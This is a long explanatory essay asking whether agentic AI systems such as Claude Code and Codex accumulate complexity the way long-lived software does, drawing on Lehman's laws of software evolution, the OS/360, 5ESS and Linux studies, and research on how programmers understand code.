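# Do agentic AI systems accumulate complexity as long-lived software does?

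## What is being compared, and what would count as accumulating complexity?

An agentic AI system is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, together with everything built around it. The model only produces text, so ordinary software, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, opens files, runs commands and keeps records from earlier sessions. Organisations use these systems to write and repair programs, process documents and answer customers, and their maintainers keep adding instructions, tools and checks.

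Ordinary software that stays in use tends to grow and become harder to work on, a pattern the computer scientist Meir Lehman described in his laws of software evolution. It is not obvious whether agentic systems do the same. Much of an agentic system is ordinary code, which should age like other code. But a good part of it is English prose in text files, and developers can replace the model at its centre with a newer one without changing the rest.

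### The parts of one agent

Coding agents are the easiest agentic systems to break into parts, because their makers document them and several publish the source code. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is typical. Anthropic states the main division in its glossary: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The table divides the harness further, mostly following Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

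| Part | What it does | Who writes it | When its text reaches the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Produces text, including requests to use a tool | Anthropic, by training | Does not apply |
| Harness code | Runs the loop, assembles the model's input, carries out tool calls | Anthropic | Never |
| System prompt | Gives general instructions for every task | Anthropic | Every call |
| Instruction file (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) | Holds a project's conventions and standing orders | Users | From the start of each session |
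| Skills | Package instructions, sometimes with scripts, for one sort of job | Users and outside suppliers | A short description at the start, the rest only on use |
| Tools | Read and edit files, run commands, search the web, reach outside services | Anthropic and outside suppliers | Names at the start for outside tools, details on use |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one session to the next | The agent | The first 200 lines or 25 KB, at the start |
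| Permission rules | Settle which actions run freely, need approval or may not run | Users and their employers | Not needed: the harness enforces them |
| Monitor | Reviews actions in the background and blocks risky ones | Anthropic | Never |

The last column matters for the whole comparison because two systems of equal size on disk can give their models very different amounts of input. *Harness^2* (2026) describes a research harness in which every editable component is a file. The harness sends its memory and hard constraints to the model on every call, but sends a skill's text only when the model invokes it. A forgotten skill therefore adds almost nothing to the model's input on unrelated tasks, whereas a forgotten line in an always-loaded file is included every time.

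Instructions and permissions also differ in how strongly they constrain an agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox (a fence around what a program can touch) an operating-system boundary. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) shows why permission rules and sandboxes should be treated separately. A program inside an intact sandbox can still destroy files in its own workspace if the permission rules allow it, and approval rules cannot restrain a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

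Writers disagree about whether to separate the harness from the scaffold. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat the harness as the part that runs the loop and the scaffold as additional software that supplies tools and memory. Gertler and colleagues use one word for both because the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents while it runs. A single word is more useful here, since either layer could accumulate complexity. The software around the model can also affect how well an agent performs. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. That is one task against six, so the exact ratio means little, but it would be odd to study only the model.

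### One task through the loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small request through Codex, the coding agent of the company OpenAI. The user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model does not receive that sentence alone. It receives a long text, the prompt, in which the request comes last. Ahead of the request stand:

- a system message, the definitions of the available tools, and the instructions that OpenAI ships for that particular model
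- a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for approval
- any standing instructions from the user's own files
- a note of the current folder and command shell

The model's first output includes a shell tool call that prints the README. Codex runs the command, appends the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again, because the model keeps nothing between calls. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call, in this case one reporting that it has added the diagram. When the user replies that the diagram lacks a bike shed, Codex sends the entire history with that reply in the next call.

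The prompt gets longer at every step, and the total data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. The prompt can't keep growing, though, because every model has a context window, a limit on the text it can handle in one call. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set size, and Claude Code starts each new session with a fresh window. Only what is stored on disk carries over between sessions and can accumulate over months: the harness code, prompts and instruction files, skills, tool connections, permission rules and memory notes.

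### Debt, and two kinds of complexity

Programmers have long used the word "debt" to describe the extra work caused by leaving code as it is. In a 1992 report on a program for managing portfolios of cash securities, Cunningham wrote that "Shipping first time code is like going into debt." A little debt speeds up the work, provided the team soon reworks the code. Until then, the interest is the extra effort of working with code that does not quite fit its purpose. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, extends the idea to other shortcuts, some of them sensible.

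*A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) gives the definition that researchers later agreed on. Technical debt consists of "design or implementation constructs that are expedient in the short term" but that can make future changes more costly or impossible. The guide adds that the debt only matters if somebody intends to change the system, a condition people tend to forget. Agentic systems usually meet this condition because the models, tools and outside services they depend on keep changing. They also have their own kinds of debt, such as a prompt worded for a model that is no longer available.

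A second distinction is between complexity that a developer could remove and complexity that the problem itself requires. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) called the first accidental and the second essential. Essential complexity consists of the data, rules and relationships that any correct program must represent, in any language. Accidental complexity comes from the means of solving the problem. Brooks's best example is the high-level programming language, which freed programmers working on, say, a payroll system from thinking about bits, registers and disks. He reports that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity.

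Both kinds are easy to find in an agent. Suppose a research agent must get its user's approval before it uploads a file. That rule comes from what the user wants, so it would still be needed with a more capable model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a clear case of the other kind. One Claude model tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the developers added code that cleared the window and started afresh. A later model did not do this, so the resets became "dead weight", as Anthropic put it, and were no longer needed.

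In that case, nobody had taken a shortcut and the code had not changed. The resets were a reasonable response to a real weakness in the earlier model, and they became accidental complexity when the model changed. The line between essential and accidental complexity in an agentic system therefore depends partly on which model it uses. Changing the model can make existing parts unnecessary, which gives developers a new source of clutter and a new occasion to remove it.

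Brooks counted as essential much of the complexity that comes from fitting in with other people's interfaces, however arbitrary, because redesigning the software alone cannot remove it. "Essential" in his sense therefore does not mean "worth having". For example, OpenCode, an open-source harness, sends its instructions about caching (the reuse of earlier computation) in the formats of all its model suppliers at once. This is tedious, but much of it is essential by Brooks's definition for as long as the suppliers differ.

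### Three claims inside one question

Saying that a system "accumulates complexity" can mean that it gets bigger, that it gets harder to change safely, or that people understand less of it. Brooks gives a reason to expect all three together. He held that complexity rises much faster than size, and he attributed to complexity both the side effects that appear when programmers extend a program and the burden of learning how it works. But he argued from experience, without measurements, and in some cases one of these changes happens without the others.

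**Size** is the easiest to check, by counting lines of code, instructions, skills, tools and memory notes at successive dates. The claim holds if additions exceed removals in most systems over a year or more, and fails if the counts level off or fall while the systems stay in use. But a count alone proves little, because a harness may grow by adding things its users want, such as a desktop app. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven harnesses and found sizes from about 5,000 lines to about 1.1 million. Most of the code in the production systems served safety, user experience and extensions, and had little to do with solving tasks. In OpenCode, roughly three-fifths of the non-test source was terminal, web and desktop clients and a kit for other developers.

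Accretion means that a system keeps parts after it no longer needs them, which is a stronger claim than growth. Detecting it requires ablation, which means removing one part and measuring what changes. If nothing gets worse across a fair range of tasks, the part was probably not needed, though a safeguard against rare accidents will also seem unneeded in any short test.

Growth doesn't always come with time or ability, either. In the same 2026 article, Anthropic compares the notes that two of its models kept while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, the older model had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. The newer one had 10 files sorted into directories and had earned three gym badges. This is only one game, but it shows that a more capable system can keep a smaller store of notes.

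**Difficulty of change** has to be measured from records of changes. Engineers call it code decay when changes take more effort, take longer or cause more errors over time. Decay is confirmed if changes made late in a system's life take more hours, involve longer waits or cause more regressions (things that worked before and now work worse) than similar changes made early on. It is refuted if the system doubles in size and none of these measures has risen.

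Bolin describes a bug that would count as evidence of accumulating complexity. When his team first added support for outside tools to Codex, the new code listed the tools in an inconsistent order. Cached computation can be reused only where the start of a prompt matches exactly, so even this small difference made calls more expensive. One bug does not establish a trend, however. A system can also become harder to work with without growing. For example, when a team switches models, an unchanged prompt may stop working as intended.

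The effort each change takes can be a misleading measure of an agent's complexity. If an AI model maintains the agent and that model improves, changes may get easier while the code gets steadily worse. A fair test would have the same model make the same kind of change in an old version of the agent and in a recent one.

**Understanding** has to be tested in the people who maintain the system. The test is whether they can predict what a change will do, say why a given rule is in the file, and find the cause of a failure, and how long this takes them. The claim holds if they do worse as the system ages, and fails if newcomers do as well with the present version as newcomers did with the first. The opacity of the model itself should not count as a sign of ageing, since even on the first day nobody could tell from its internal numbers why it chose one action over another.

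A system can even become easier to understand as it grows. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, retell the case of Anthropic's research agent, which sends several subordinate agents to search in parallel. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, and the developers could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, bad choice of sources or broken tools. They then added tracing, which records what each part does during a run. This meant more code, but it helped them understand the system better and locate the failures.

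Cunningham's portfolio program is a similar case from ordinary software. It had grown to about four megabytes of source code, yet every member of the small team still had at least a general knowledge of all of it, and the team had revised or rewritten the mature sections many times. He describes how replacing an old design could leave the program simpler even after new features were added. This is a developer's account of his own product, so it shows that growth without decay is possible, but not that it is common. A team can also lose its understanding of code that hasn't changed. Brooks called staff turnover a disaster because people take their knowledge with them when they leave.

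### The agent's own code and the code it writes

With coding agents, it is easy to confuse the agentic system with the software it produces for its users, such as a payroll program or a website. An agent can leave a customer's payroll program hopelessly tangled without becoming any more complex itself. Ge and colleagues make this distinction in their survey, which reviews research on developing and maintaining agents and excludes studies of agents that merely do programming work for others.

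The distinction is a good one, and the comparison with long-lived software concerns the agentic system. But the quality of what agents write still matters to that comparison, because agents now write parts of agentic systems. Gertler and colleagues report that leading coding agents generate portions of their own harness code and configuration. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a software product that a team at OpenAI built in five months with no code written by hand. Codex wrote the application, tests, documentation, monitoring and internal tools, and so created much of the environment in which it then had to work.

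The same thing happens with the prose parts. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, an open-source harness, runs a background agent that writes new skills from completed tasks and patches old ones. In Codex, a background agent extracts and consolidates the memory that carries over between sessions. Google's Gemini CLI has an agent that uses past sessions to propose changes to its skills, but puts them in an inbox, where a person has to review them.

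## How does software in use grow and decay?

Researchers have followed ordinary software for long enough to check whether it gets bigger and harder to change with age. The work began at IBM in 1968, when Meir Lehman studied how the company's programmers worked. IBM took little notice of the study, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013), a review of some forty years of research. But it led Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady to the release records of OS/360, IBM's mainframe operating system, and they drew the first laws of software evolution from those records.

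### Programs that nobody can finish

Lehman at first meant his laws for large programs, the kind that a team with several layers of managers maintains for many users. That boundary proved vague because programs of similar size could behave quite differently. In 1980 he replaced it with three classes based on what a program is for.

An S-type program meets a fixed specification. For example, a program that finds every way to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another is either correct or incorrect, and once it is correct nobody has a reason to change it. A P-type program approximates the solution to a problem that people can state exactly but that no computer can solve exactly in a reasonable time, such as choosing the best move in chess. Programmers may find better approximations, but the rules of chess stay the same. An E-type program does a job in the human world, such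 as running a payroll or connecting telephone calls. Lehman's laws cover only E-type programs.

Lehman, in *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited*, explains why software in use needs to be adapted and extended. Developers have limited time and money, so they build assumptions about users, equipment and business practice into the program. As the world changes, more of those assumptions become false. The program itself speeds this up, because people work differently once they have it. Developers also leave features out of early versions to meet a budget or a deadline, and users who have to do that work by hand eventually ask for the missing features. Lehman therefore treated the need to adapt a program and the need to add to it as separate laws, though they look alike.

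By 1996 he had stated eight laws, which the table gives in plain words.

| Law | First stated | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuing change | 1974 | Users grow less satisfied with a program unless its maintainers keep adapting it |
| Increasing complexity | 1974 | Changes make a program more complex and harder to evolve unless somebody works to prevent it |
| Self-regulation | 1974 | Feedback regulates a program's evolution, so size and similar measures follow smooth long-run trends |
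| Conservation of organisational stability | 1978 | An organisation's average rate of work on a program stays about constant |
| Conservation of familiarity | 1978 | Developers and users must keep up with the program, which limits how much it can grow from release to release |
| Continuing growth | 1991, in a footnote; 1996 as a law | Maintainers must keep adding functions to keep users satisfied |
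| Declining quality | 1996 | Quality appears to fall unless maintainers rigorously adapt the program to changes around it |
| Feedback system | 1974 as an idea; 1996 as a law | Evolution is a feedback process with many loops, levels and participants |

Sources differ on some of these dates. *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution* (Lehman, Ramil and colleagues, 1997) gives 1980 for the laws of organisational stability, familiarity and continuing growth, but Herraiz and colleagues reprint 1978 versions of the first two. The wording also changed. For example, the familiarity law was originally a limit on how much a release could safely add.

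The law of increasing complexity matters most for decay. Lehman argued that each change adds unplanned connections between parts of the program, so the next change has more side effects to deal with. A team can ignore this and spend more effort on every later change, or it can tidy the structure and have less effort left for new features. With limited resources, growth slows either way. Many later studies tested whether growth slows, because size is easy to count, and much of the dispute about the laws comes from how the results were interpreted.

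### The OS/360 releases

OS/360 was about twelve years old when Belady and Lehman (1976) published their analysis of it in *A model of large program development*. IBM had shipped more than twenty releases, which fixed faults, supported new hardware and added functions. For each release, they had the date, the size in modules (the system's functional building blocks) and the number of modules that programmers had touched. This gave them 21 usable sets of observations.

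Single releases varied a lot, but the long-run trends were simple. If R is a release's place in the sequence, then roughly:

- size in modules = 760 + 200 × R
- share of modules touched = 0.14 + 0.0012 × R²

Programmers handled about 11 modules a day over nearly the whole period, despite better tools, more use of high-level languages and growing experience. The law of organisational stability is based on regularities like this.

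The two curves together suggest decay. On the trend lines, programmers touched about 300 of the 1,760 modules in release 5 and nearly 3,000 of the 4,760 in release 20. Each release added about 200 modules, so programmers touched about ten times as many modules for the same net growth. This is only rough evidence, because a late release may have contained more repairs, or more new functions inside existing modules. Belady and Lehman used the share of modules touched to define complexity because they had data for it, but they called this definition "clearly inadequate", since it does not separate the organisation of the system from the kind of work that programmers did on it.

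They also found what looked like a limit on how much a release could add. The three releases that added more than about 400 modules all ran into trouble. IBM had to follow one with an unplanned clean-up release, and the other two brought schedule slips and disappointing performance. After the last of the three, release 20, the system split into at least two separate ones. Three cases are few, but the limit barely changed in almost a decade.

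To explain the trend, Belady and Lehman built a simple model of how faults accumulate. In the model, every round of changes removes some faults and introduces new ones. Programmers in the next round face the remaining original faults, faults that came from repairing the originals, faults from repairing those repairs, and so on. The number of possible histories for a fault doubles with each round, so the mixture becomes more complicated even if the total number of faults stays level or falls. The model shows how a system could get harder to maintain without becoming buggier, but its rates of repair and error are assumed, so it does not establish that this happened to OS/360.

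Critics objected that 21 observations could not support anything called a law. Lehman replied that he had never derived the laws from statistical models, and that he had used the fitted curves only to guide his interpretation of what he knew about the process. He also admitted that "a strong intuition" had influenced his choice of the word "law". His group later examined a financial transaction system from the company Logica, which grew from 977 to 2,699 modules over 21 releases. They cautiously concluded that the new data did not contradict the laws.

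### Fifteen years of changes to a telephone switch

The OS/360 records described whole releases, so they could not show whether individual changes were getting harder. The maintainers of 5ESS, a telephone switching system from AT&T and later Lucent, had recorded every edit for over fifteen years, with its date, its author, the lines added and deleted, and the request that prompted it. The full system had roughly 100 million lines of source code, and more than 10,000 developers had worked on it. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) used these records to test the near-unanimous feeling among developers that the code was getting worse. The analysis covered one subsystem of about 100 modules and 2,500 files, with some 130,000 recorded edits.

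They judged decay by effort, delay and errors, but counted code as decayed only if it was harder to change than it should be, which excludes code that is difficult because its task is difficult. Decayed code can still work correctly and even gain value, because the changes that damage its structure also add features that customers want. For example, the early designers of telephone switches assumed that a subscriber's phone stays in one place, so developers later had to add support for mobile phones to code that was never meant for it.

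The company's schedules and quality standards were more or less fixed, so any decay should have appeared mainly as extra effort. But the company recorded hours only for whole features, and the researchers had usable figures for just 54 features. They therefore looked for symptoms of decay in the change records.

One symptom was a rise in the share of changes that touched more than one file. Such changes tend to be harder, because a developer has to learn unfamiliar code and is more likely to alter something that other parts rely on. The share fell during early development, reached a low of under 2% in 1989 and rose to more than 5% by 1996. The trend was statistically significant, though about 19 in 20 changes still touched a single file at the end.

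The researchers also mapped the modules, placing two close together if developers had often changed them at the same time. The map for 1988 had two distinct clusters, so a developer working in one could mostly ignore the other. The distance between the clusters, relative to their spread, was 6.4. It dropped to 3.8 in 1989 and 3.6 in 1996, by which time no separate clusters were visible. Most of the measured drop happened in a single year, which looks more like the effect of a particular project than of gradual decay. But each map used the whole history of changes up to its date, so later shifts would have shown up only weakly.

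Finally, the team fitted a statistical model to the 54 features and found that those whose changes touched many files tended to take more hours. The model accounted for 38% of the variation in effort. It also implied that features with more edits took less effort, an odd result that the researchers traced to about five unusual cases.

Eick and colleagues called their evidence "mixed, but on the whole persuasive", which seems right. Several indicators moved as decay would predict, and developers' own accounts agreed. But the subsystem was also growing, which could explain some of the wider changes and some of the blurring between modules. During the same years, one of the organisations stopped assigning each module to an owner and made developers responsible for whole features, letting them edit whatever they needed. This could have widened changes even without decay in the code. The team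 found no dramatic or widespread decay, which did not surprise them in a successful product that was still gaining features. A system that had decayed beyond use would not have left fifteen years of records to study. The team also did not use their model of the 54 features to compare the hours that similar changes took early and late in the system's life, which would have been the most direct test. Graves and Mockus analysed effort separately on larger data sets, but had to estimate the hours for individual changes from recorded totals.

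### Where the faults appeared

Researchers could also use the same change records to predict which parts of the code would go wrong. In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, Graves, Karr and colleagues studied 80 modules of the switch, totalling about 1.5 million lines. Using only records up to 31 March 1994, they tried to predict how more than 1,500 fault reports from the following two years would be distributed across the modules.

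The number of times developers had changed a module predicted its faults better than its length did. Once the model included the change history, adding length did not improve the predictions. Adding the usual measures of code complexity didn't either, because in this system they rose and fell almost exactly with length. Knowing how many developers had worked on a module, or how often it changed together with other modules, also didn't help.

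The most successful model added up a contribution from every past change to a module:

fault potential ∝ sum over changes of e^(−0.75 × age in years) × log(lines added + lines deleted)

A change made a year ago therefore counts a little under half as much as one made today, and one made two years ago about a fifth as much. Because of the logarithm, a 100-line change counts only twice as much as a 10-line change. In a related model, a module whose code was a year older on average had about a third fewer faults than an otherwise similar one.

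This fits poorly with the idea that code decays simply because it ages. On this evidence, code that developers leave alone becomes safer, and recently changed code carries the most risk. This may be partly because developers change a module often when they are building difficult features there, and difficult features produce faults in any code. Graves and colleagues found it hard to improve on a comparison model that just assumed each module's future faults would be proportional to its past ones. The result gives good reason to think that changes bring faults, but it provides no evidence that changes to the switch became riskier over the years, because the formula treats changes of the same size and age alike, whether they come early or late in the system's life.

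### Linux grows faster than expected

Companies rarely let outsiders study their code, so for decades the evidence for the laws came from a handful of commercial systems. Linux let researchers test the laws more openly, because anyone can download old versions of its kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2000, Godfrey and Tu measured 96 kernel versions in *Evolution in Open Source Software*. They had expected growth to slow as the code got bigger. Earlier work by Lehman's collaborator Turski had suggested an inverse-square rule, under which a program that doubles in size grows only a quarter as fast.

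Linux did the opposite. With X as the number of days since version 1.0 came out in March 1994, the size of the development versions closely followed this curve:

lines of code, without comments = 0.21 × X² + 252 × X + 90,055

On that curve, the kernel's growth rate rises from about 250 lines a day to more than 1,100 by January 2000. The kernel grew from 165,000 lines to about 2.2 million in under six years, counting comments and blank lines.

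The growth is less alarming than it looks, partly because almost all the largest files were drivers, the code that operates particular hardware devices. Israeli and Feitelson point out in *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution* that drivers and code for particular processors make up a major part of the kernel but are practically outside its core, and that any one installation uses only a small portion of them. A new driver for a network card makes the kernel bigger without making the driver for a printer port harder to change. Linux was also attracting more people. By 2000, its credits file listed over 300 significant contributors, and companies such as IBM were supplying code. Lehman's argument that growth slows assumes limited resources, but Linux's resources were growing with the program.

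Israeli and Feitelson extended the record to 810 versions over 14 years. Besides lines of code, they counted features such as system calls (the requests that other programs can make of the kernel), and the kernel kept growing by these measures too. As Herraiz and colleagues summarise the findings, growth accelerated until version 2.5 and was linear from then on. The change coincided with a new release policy that merged the stable and experimental lines of development. On closer inspection, even the earlier accelerating growth consisted of a series of straight segments.

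Israeli and Feitelson measured the cyclomatic complexity of Linux, a standard count of the independent paths through a piece of code. The average per function fell over the years, and a composite maintainability score rose. The review by Herraiz and colleagues therefore lists the laws of increasing complexity and declining quality as contradicted by Linux.

That verdict seems too strong for increasing complexity. Israeli and Feitelson explain that the average fell mainly because developers added many small functions. Adding small functions can lower the average even if the difficult functions stay as difficult as before. Besides, Lehman was mostly concerned with connections between parts of a program, which the complexity of a single function does not measure. The 5ESS study did examine connections and found more of them, so the Linux and 5ESS results can both be correct.

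### What it takes to restore a program

Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, maintainers can work to reduce complexity, and the OS/360 records include examples. After periods of fast growth, IBM put out releases with little or no new function, in which programmers mostly corrected, restructured and rewrote existing code. The system hardly grew during these releases and sometimes shrank. This work took up whole release cycles, in which customers received few new features. It also did not reverse the long-run trend, since the share of modules changed in each release kept rising on the fitted curve. The trend might have been steeper without these releases, but one system is not enough evidence to tell.

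The programming language Perl was in worse condition than Linux, though both are successful open-source projects with many contributors. Godfrey and Tu report that Perl's maintainers had begun a massive redesign of the core because they considered the existing one almost unmaintainable. One core developer, Chip Salzenberg, said that newcomers needed "indoctrination in all the mysteries" before they could make significant changes without breaking more than they added. Godfrey and Tu also note that project leaders have trouble persuading volunteers to restructure code, since writing new code is more fun.

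Preventive maintenance is harder to evaluate than rescuing a decayed system. Eick and colleagues mention "suggestive indications" that maintenance aimed purely at keeping code easy to change can slow decay, but they were still investigating whether it worked and was worth the money. A small team rewrote the mature sections of Cunningham's portfolio program many times, which suggests that preventive maintenance can work if it starts early. By Lehman's reasoning, this work always shares a budget with new features, so it is easy to postpone. Belady and Lehman's original law of continuing change says that a system keeps changing until it is more cost-effective to freeze it and build a new one.

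### Which laws have held up

Herraiz and colleagues list nine sets of studies that tested the laws on open-source software. All nine support continuing change and continuing growth. Eight contradict increasing complexity, and the exception was a qualitative review of eight projects. Seven contradict the constant work rate, at least in part. Results on self-regulation and familiarity are mixed. Neamtiu (2011) studied 705 releases of nine programs and found that only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program.

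Studies consistently find that software in use grows, partly because researchers choose programs that people still use and maintain, which are the ones most likely to have grown. Koch's sample of 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge included many abandoned ones, and two-thirds of the sample had just one developer. Abandoned projects stop growing, but the laws no longer apply to them.

How fast programs grow is much less certain. About 40% of Koch's projects grew faster than linearly, and these were usually the large ones with many participants. But Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) found such growth "only exceptionally" in a sample of large open-source systems and reported that many grew linearly. Herraiz and colleagues cite the same study as extending the early Linux result to 19 projects, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The type of organisation may also matter.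 In a 1988 thesis, Pirzada compared versions of the Unix operating system and found that growth slowed as the laws predict only in the commercial branch, while the research and academic branches kept growing rapidly. Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the deterioration.

Part of the disagreement is about units. Lehman measured size in modules and time in release numbers. When Godfrey and Tu plotted lines of code against calendar time, he called their Linux result an anomaly. He thought lines of code depended too much on individual programmers' habits. In later comparisons of thousands of systems, the size measures gave similar results, so this objection probably isn't enough to defend the prediction of slowing growth.

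The eight-to-one count against increasing complexity is the hardest result to interpret. Herraiz and colleagues take it to mean that later changes are no more difficult than earlier ones. Most of the studies, however, measured size over time and treated steady or accelerating growth as evidence against the law. A project can keep growing by recruiting more people, adding parts that hardly interact, or regularly cleaning up its code, so continued growth doesn't show that individual changes stayed easy. The studies do refute the claim that a program's growth must slow down. The 5ESS records remain the most direct evidence here on whether changes get harder, but they come from one subsystem of one product.

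## Why does old software become hard to understand, and what does that cost?

The change records of the 5ESS telephone switch show edits spreading over more files, but they don't record what the developers knew when they made those edits. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that a program's health depends on this knowledge. He saw the programmers' understanding of how the program handles its part of the world as the main product of programming, and the code and documentation as secondary.

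### The theory in the programmers' heads

Naur called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory can do something well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For example, someone who has Newton's theory of mechanics knows that force equals mass times acceleration and also sees that the law applies to both pendulums and planets. Naur thought nobody could reduce the ability to see such connections to written rules, because it depends on recognising similarities, much as people recognise a face or a tune.

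A programmer with the theory of a program can explain what each part of the code corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is. The programmer can also see which existing part a new request resembles, and this matters most as the program ages. There are usually many ways to make a change and get correct results, but only someone who knows the design can tell which ones extend it naturally and which are patches stuck onto it. A program can therefore decay through a series of changes even though each one produces correct results.

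Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different machine. Group B had the annotated code, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, because it had overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. Group A immediately spotted the mistakes and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

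Naur concluded from such cases that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. This becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can make it intelligently. Newcomers can learn the theory by working closely with people who have it, but Naur called rebuilding it from documentation alone "strictly impossible". He thought a new team would usually do better to discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

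### How much can documents and tests carry?

The compiler case is too weak to support "strictly impossible", because it shows only that one set of documents was not enough for one team. Much of what people know when they leave is fairly mundane, such as which customer asked for an exception or why a limit is set at 500. A comment can record facts like these, and an automated test can stop a newcomer from breaking a feature they have never heard of. Naur himself thought that a team would rarely have to start from documents alone, since some knowledge of the original theory nearly always survives.

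There is some field evidence that better writing would help. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded how professional developers used their computers over two weeks. They then replayed 200 sessions in which somebody had spent more than 20 minutes trying to understand something, and looked for the causes. Missing or insufficient comments played a part in 46% of the sessions, and missing or unclear documents in 40%. Meaningless names in the code played a part in 38%. (A session could have several causes.)

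These causes are the researchers' judgements, and they did not test whether comments would have shortened the sessions. Comparing commented with uncommented code would not settle this either, because *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* (2026) found that comments tend to appear in large, complex and hard-to-read code. Commented code could therefore look harder to understand even if the comments help.

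A more practical problem is that developers often don't write down what they know. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) found that developers at Microsoft who wanted to know why some code existed read the code first and then asked a colleague. They very rarely recorded the answer, so the next person had to find it out again. Adding a comment meant going through the whole process of submitting a code change. Some developers also felt that their answer wasn't authoritative enough, or worried that a comment under their name would make them the expert. Developers do sometimes add comments, as they did in 30 of the sessions that Xia and colleagues replayed.

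Existing documents also go out of date. The developers LaToza and colleagues interviewed said they almost never updated design documents, while survey respondents said their teams kept about half of these documents current. The researchers could not reconcile the two answers.

The objection seems right about individual facts but weaker about design. A comment can preserve the reason for a special case. But group B had the relevant pages and did not see that they applied to its changes, and more pages might not have helped. Levy and Feitelson argue in *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems* that understanding a whole system is a different activity from understanding a piece of code. They base this on interviews with experienced developers, architects and managers.

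### How developers spend their time

The recordings by Xia and colleagues cover 78 developers on seven projects at two Chinese outsourcing companies, for a total of 3,148 working hours. Their software used mouse and keyboard activity in all applications to infer what each developer was doing. On average, the time divided up as follows:

- 58% on comprehension, such as reading code or inspecting a program's output
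- 24% on navigation, such as searching and following links
- 5% on editing code
- 13% on everything else

The 58% includes more than time spent understanding old code. Nearly half of it was spent in web browsers, where developers often looked up error messages and code examples. That is comprehension too, but a developer working on a new program would also need to do a lot of it.

The study also found little evidence that age alone makes a program harder to understand. A project's age had almost no correlation with comprehension time (0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with only seven projects, aged 14 to 68 months, this is a weak test of what happens over decades. The number of outside libraries in a project had a much stronger correlation with comprehension time, at 0.88. Developers with under three years in the profession spent 66% of their time on comprehension, compared with 44% for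 those with more than five years.

LaToza and colleagues studied what developers at Microsoft found difficult. They invited 1,000 developers to each of two surveys, analysed 104 and 176 responses, and interviewed 11 people. Of 19 possible problems, the one developers most often called serious was understanding the reasons behind a piece of code (66%), and 82% agreed that it takes a lot of effort to find out why code is written the way it is. Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant likewise say that when developers look at a project's history, they most often want to learn why changes were made.

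Of the developers, 56% had serious trouble understanding code that someone else wrote, but only 17% had such trouble with code they had written "a while ago". This fits Naur's argument, since the gap would probably be smaller if the text of a program contained most of what a reader needs. The size of the gap matters more than the exact percentages, because these are opinions from people who chose to reply, and "agree" included "somewhat agree". New people also need time to catch up, which is the concern behind Lehman's familiarity law.

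### What tangled code costs

Banker, Datar and colleagues (1990), in *Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs*, tried to put a price on complexity at a regional bank. They studied 65 maintenance projects on 17 systems written in COBOL, a language for business programs. A typical project took about 1,000 hours. The researchers estimated how those hours depended on three properties of the code, while holding constant:

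- the size of the task, in lines of code and in functions delivered
- the share of the work done by the most highly rated developers
- whether the team was new to the system
- the design method and the speed of the programming environment
- whether operational errors increased afterwards

Procedures, the named blocks of work inside a program, were cheapest to maintain at about 45 statements each. Systems with much longer or shorter procedures cost more, and a difference of one standard deviation from the bank's average added about 30% to the cost of a project. Jumps from one section of code to another also raised costs, by about 15% for a similar deviation, because programmers had to keep several distant sections in mind at once.

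Splitting a program into smaller modules (separate files of code) doesn't necessarily make it easier to maintain. Systems with smaller modules cost about 10% more to maintain, perhaps because each change involved more files and more connections between them.

In total, Banker and colleagues attributed about 30% of the bank's maintenance costs, or 20% of costs over the life of the software, to high complexity. I would treat these totals as rough, since the complexity scores were averages for just 17 systems, which may have differed in ways the model left out. The study also compared different systems rather than following any of them as it aged. Staff generally considered the systems from the mid-1970s harder to maintain, but programmers in that decade may have designed them worse from the start.

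*System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity* (Sturtevant, 2013) compares different parts of one mature commercial product over eight releases. Sturtevant traced which source files depended on which others, directly or through other files. Some files belonged to a large "core", where chains of dependencies looped back on themselves through much of the system. Files at the periphery had few such connections. A change in the core could in principle affect a great deal of other code, so making one safely takes more knowledge.

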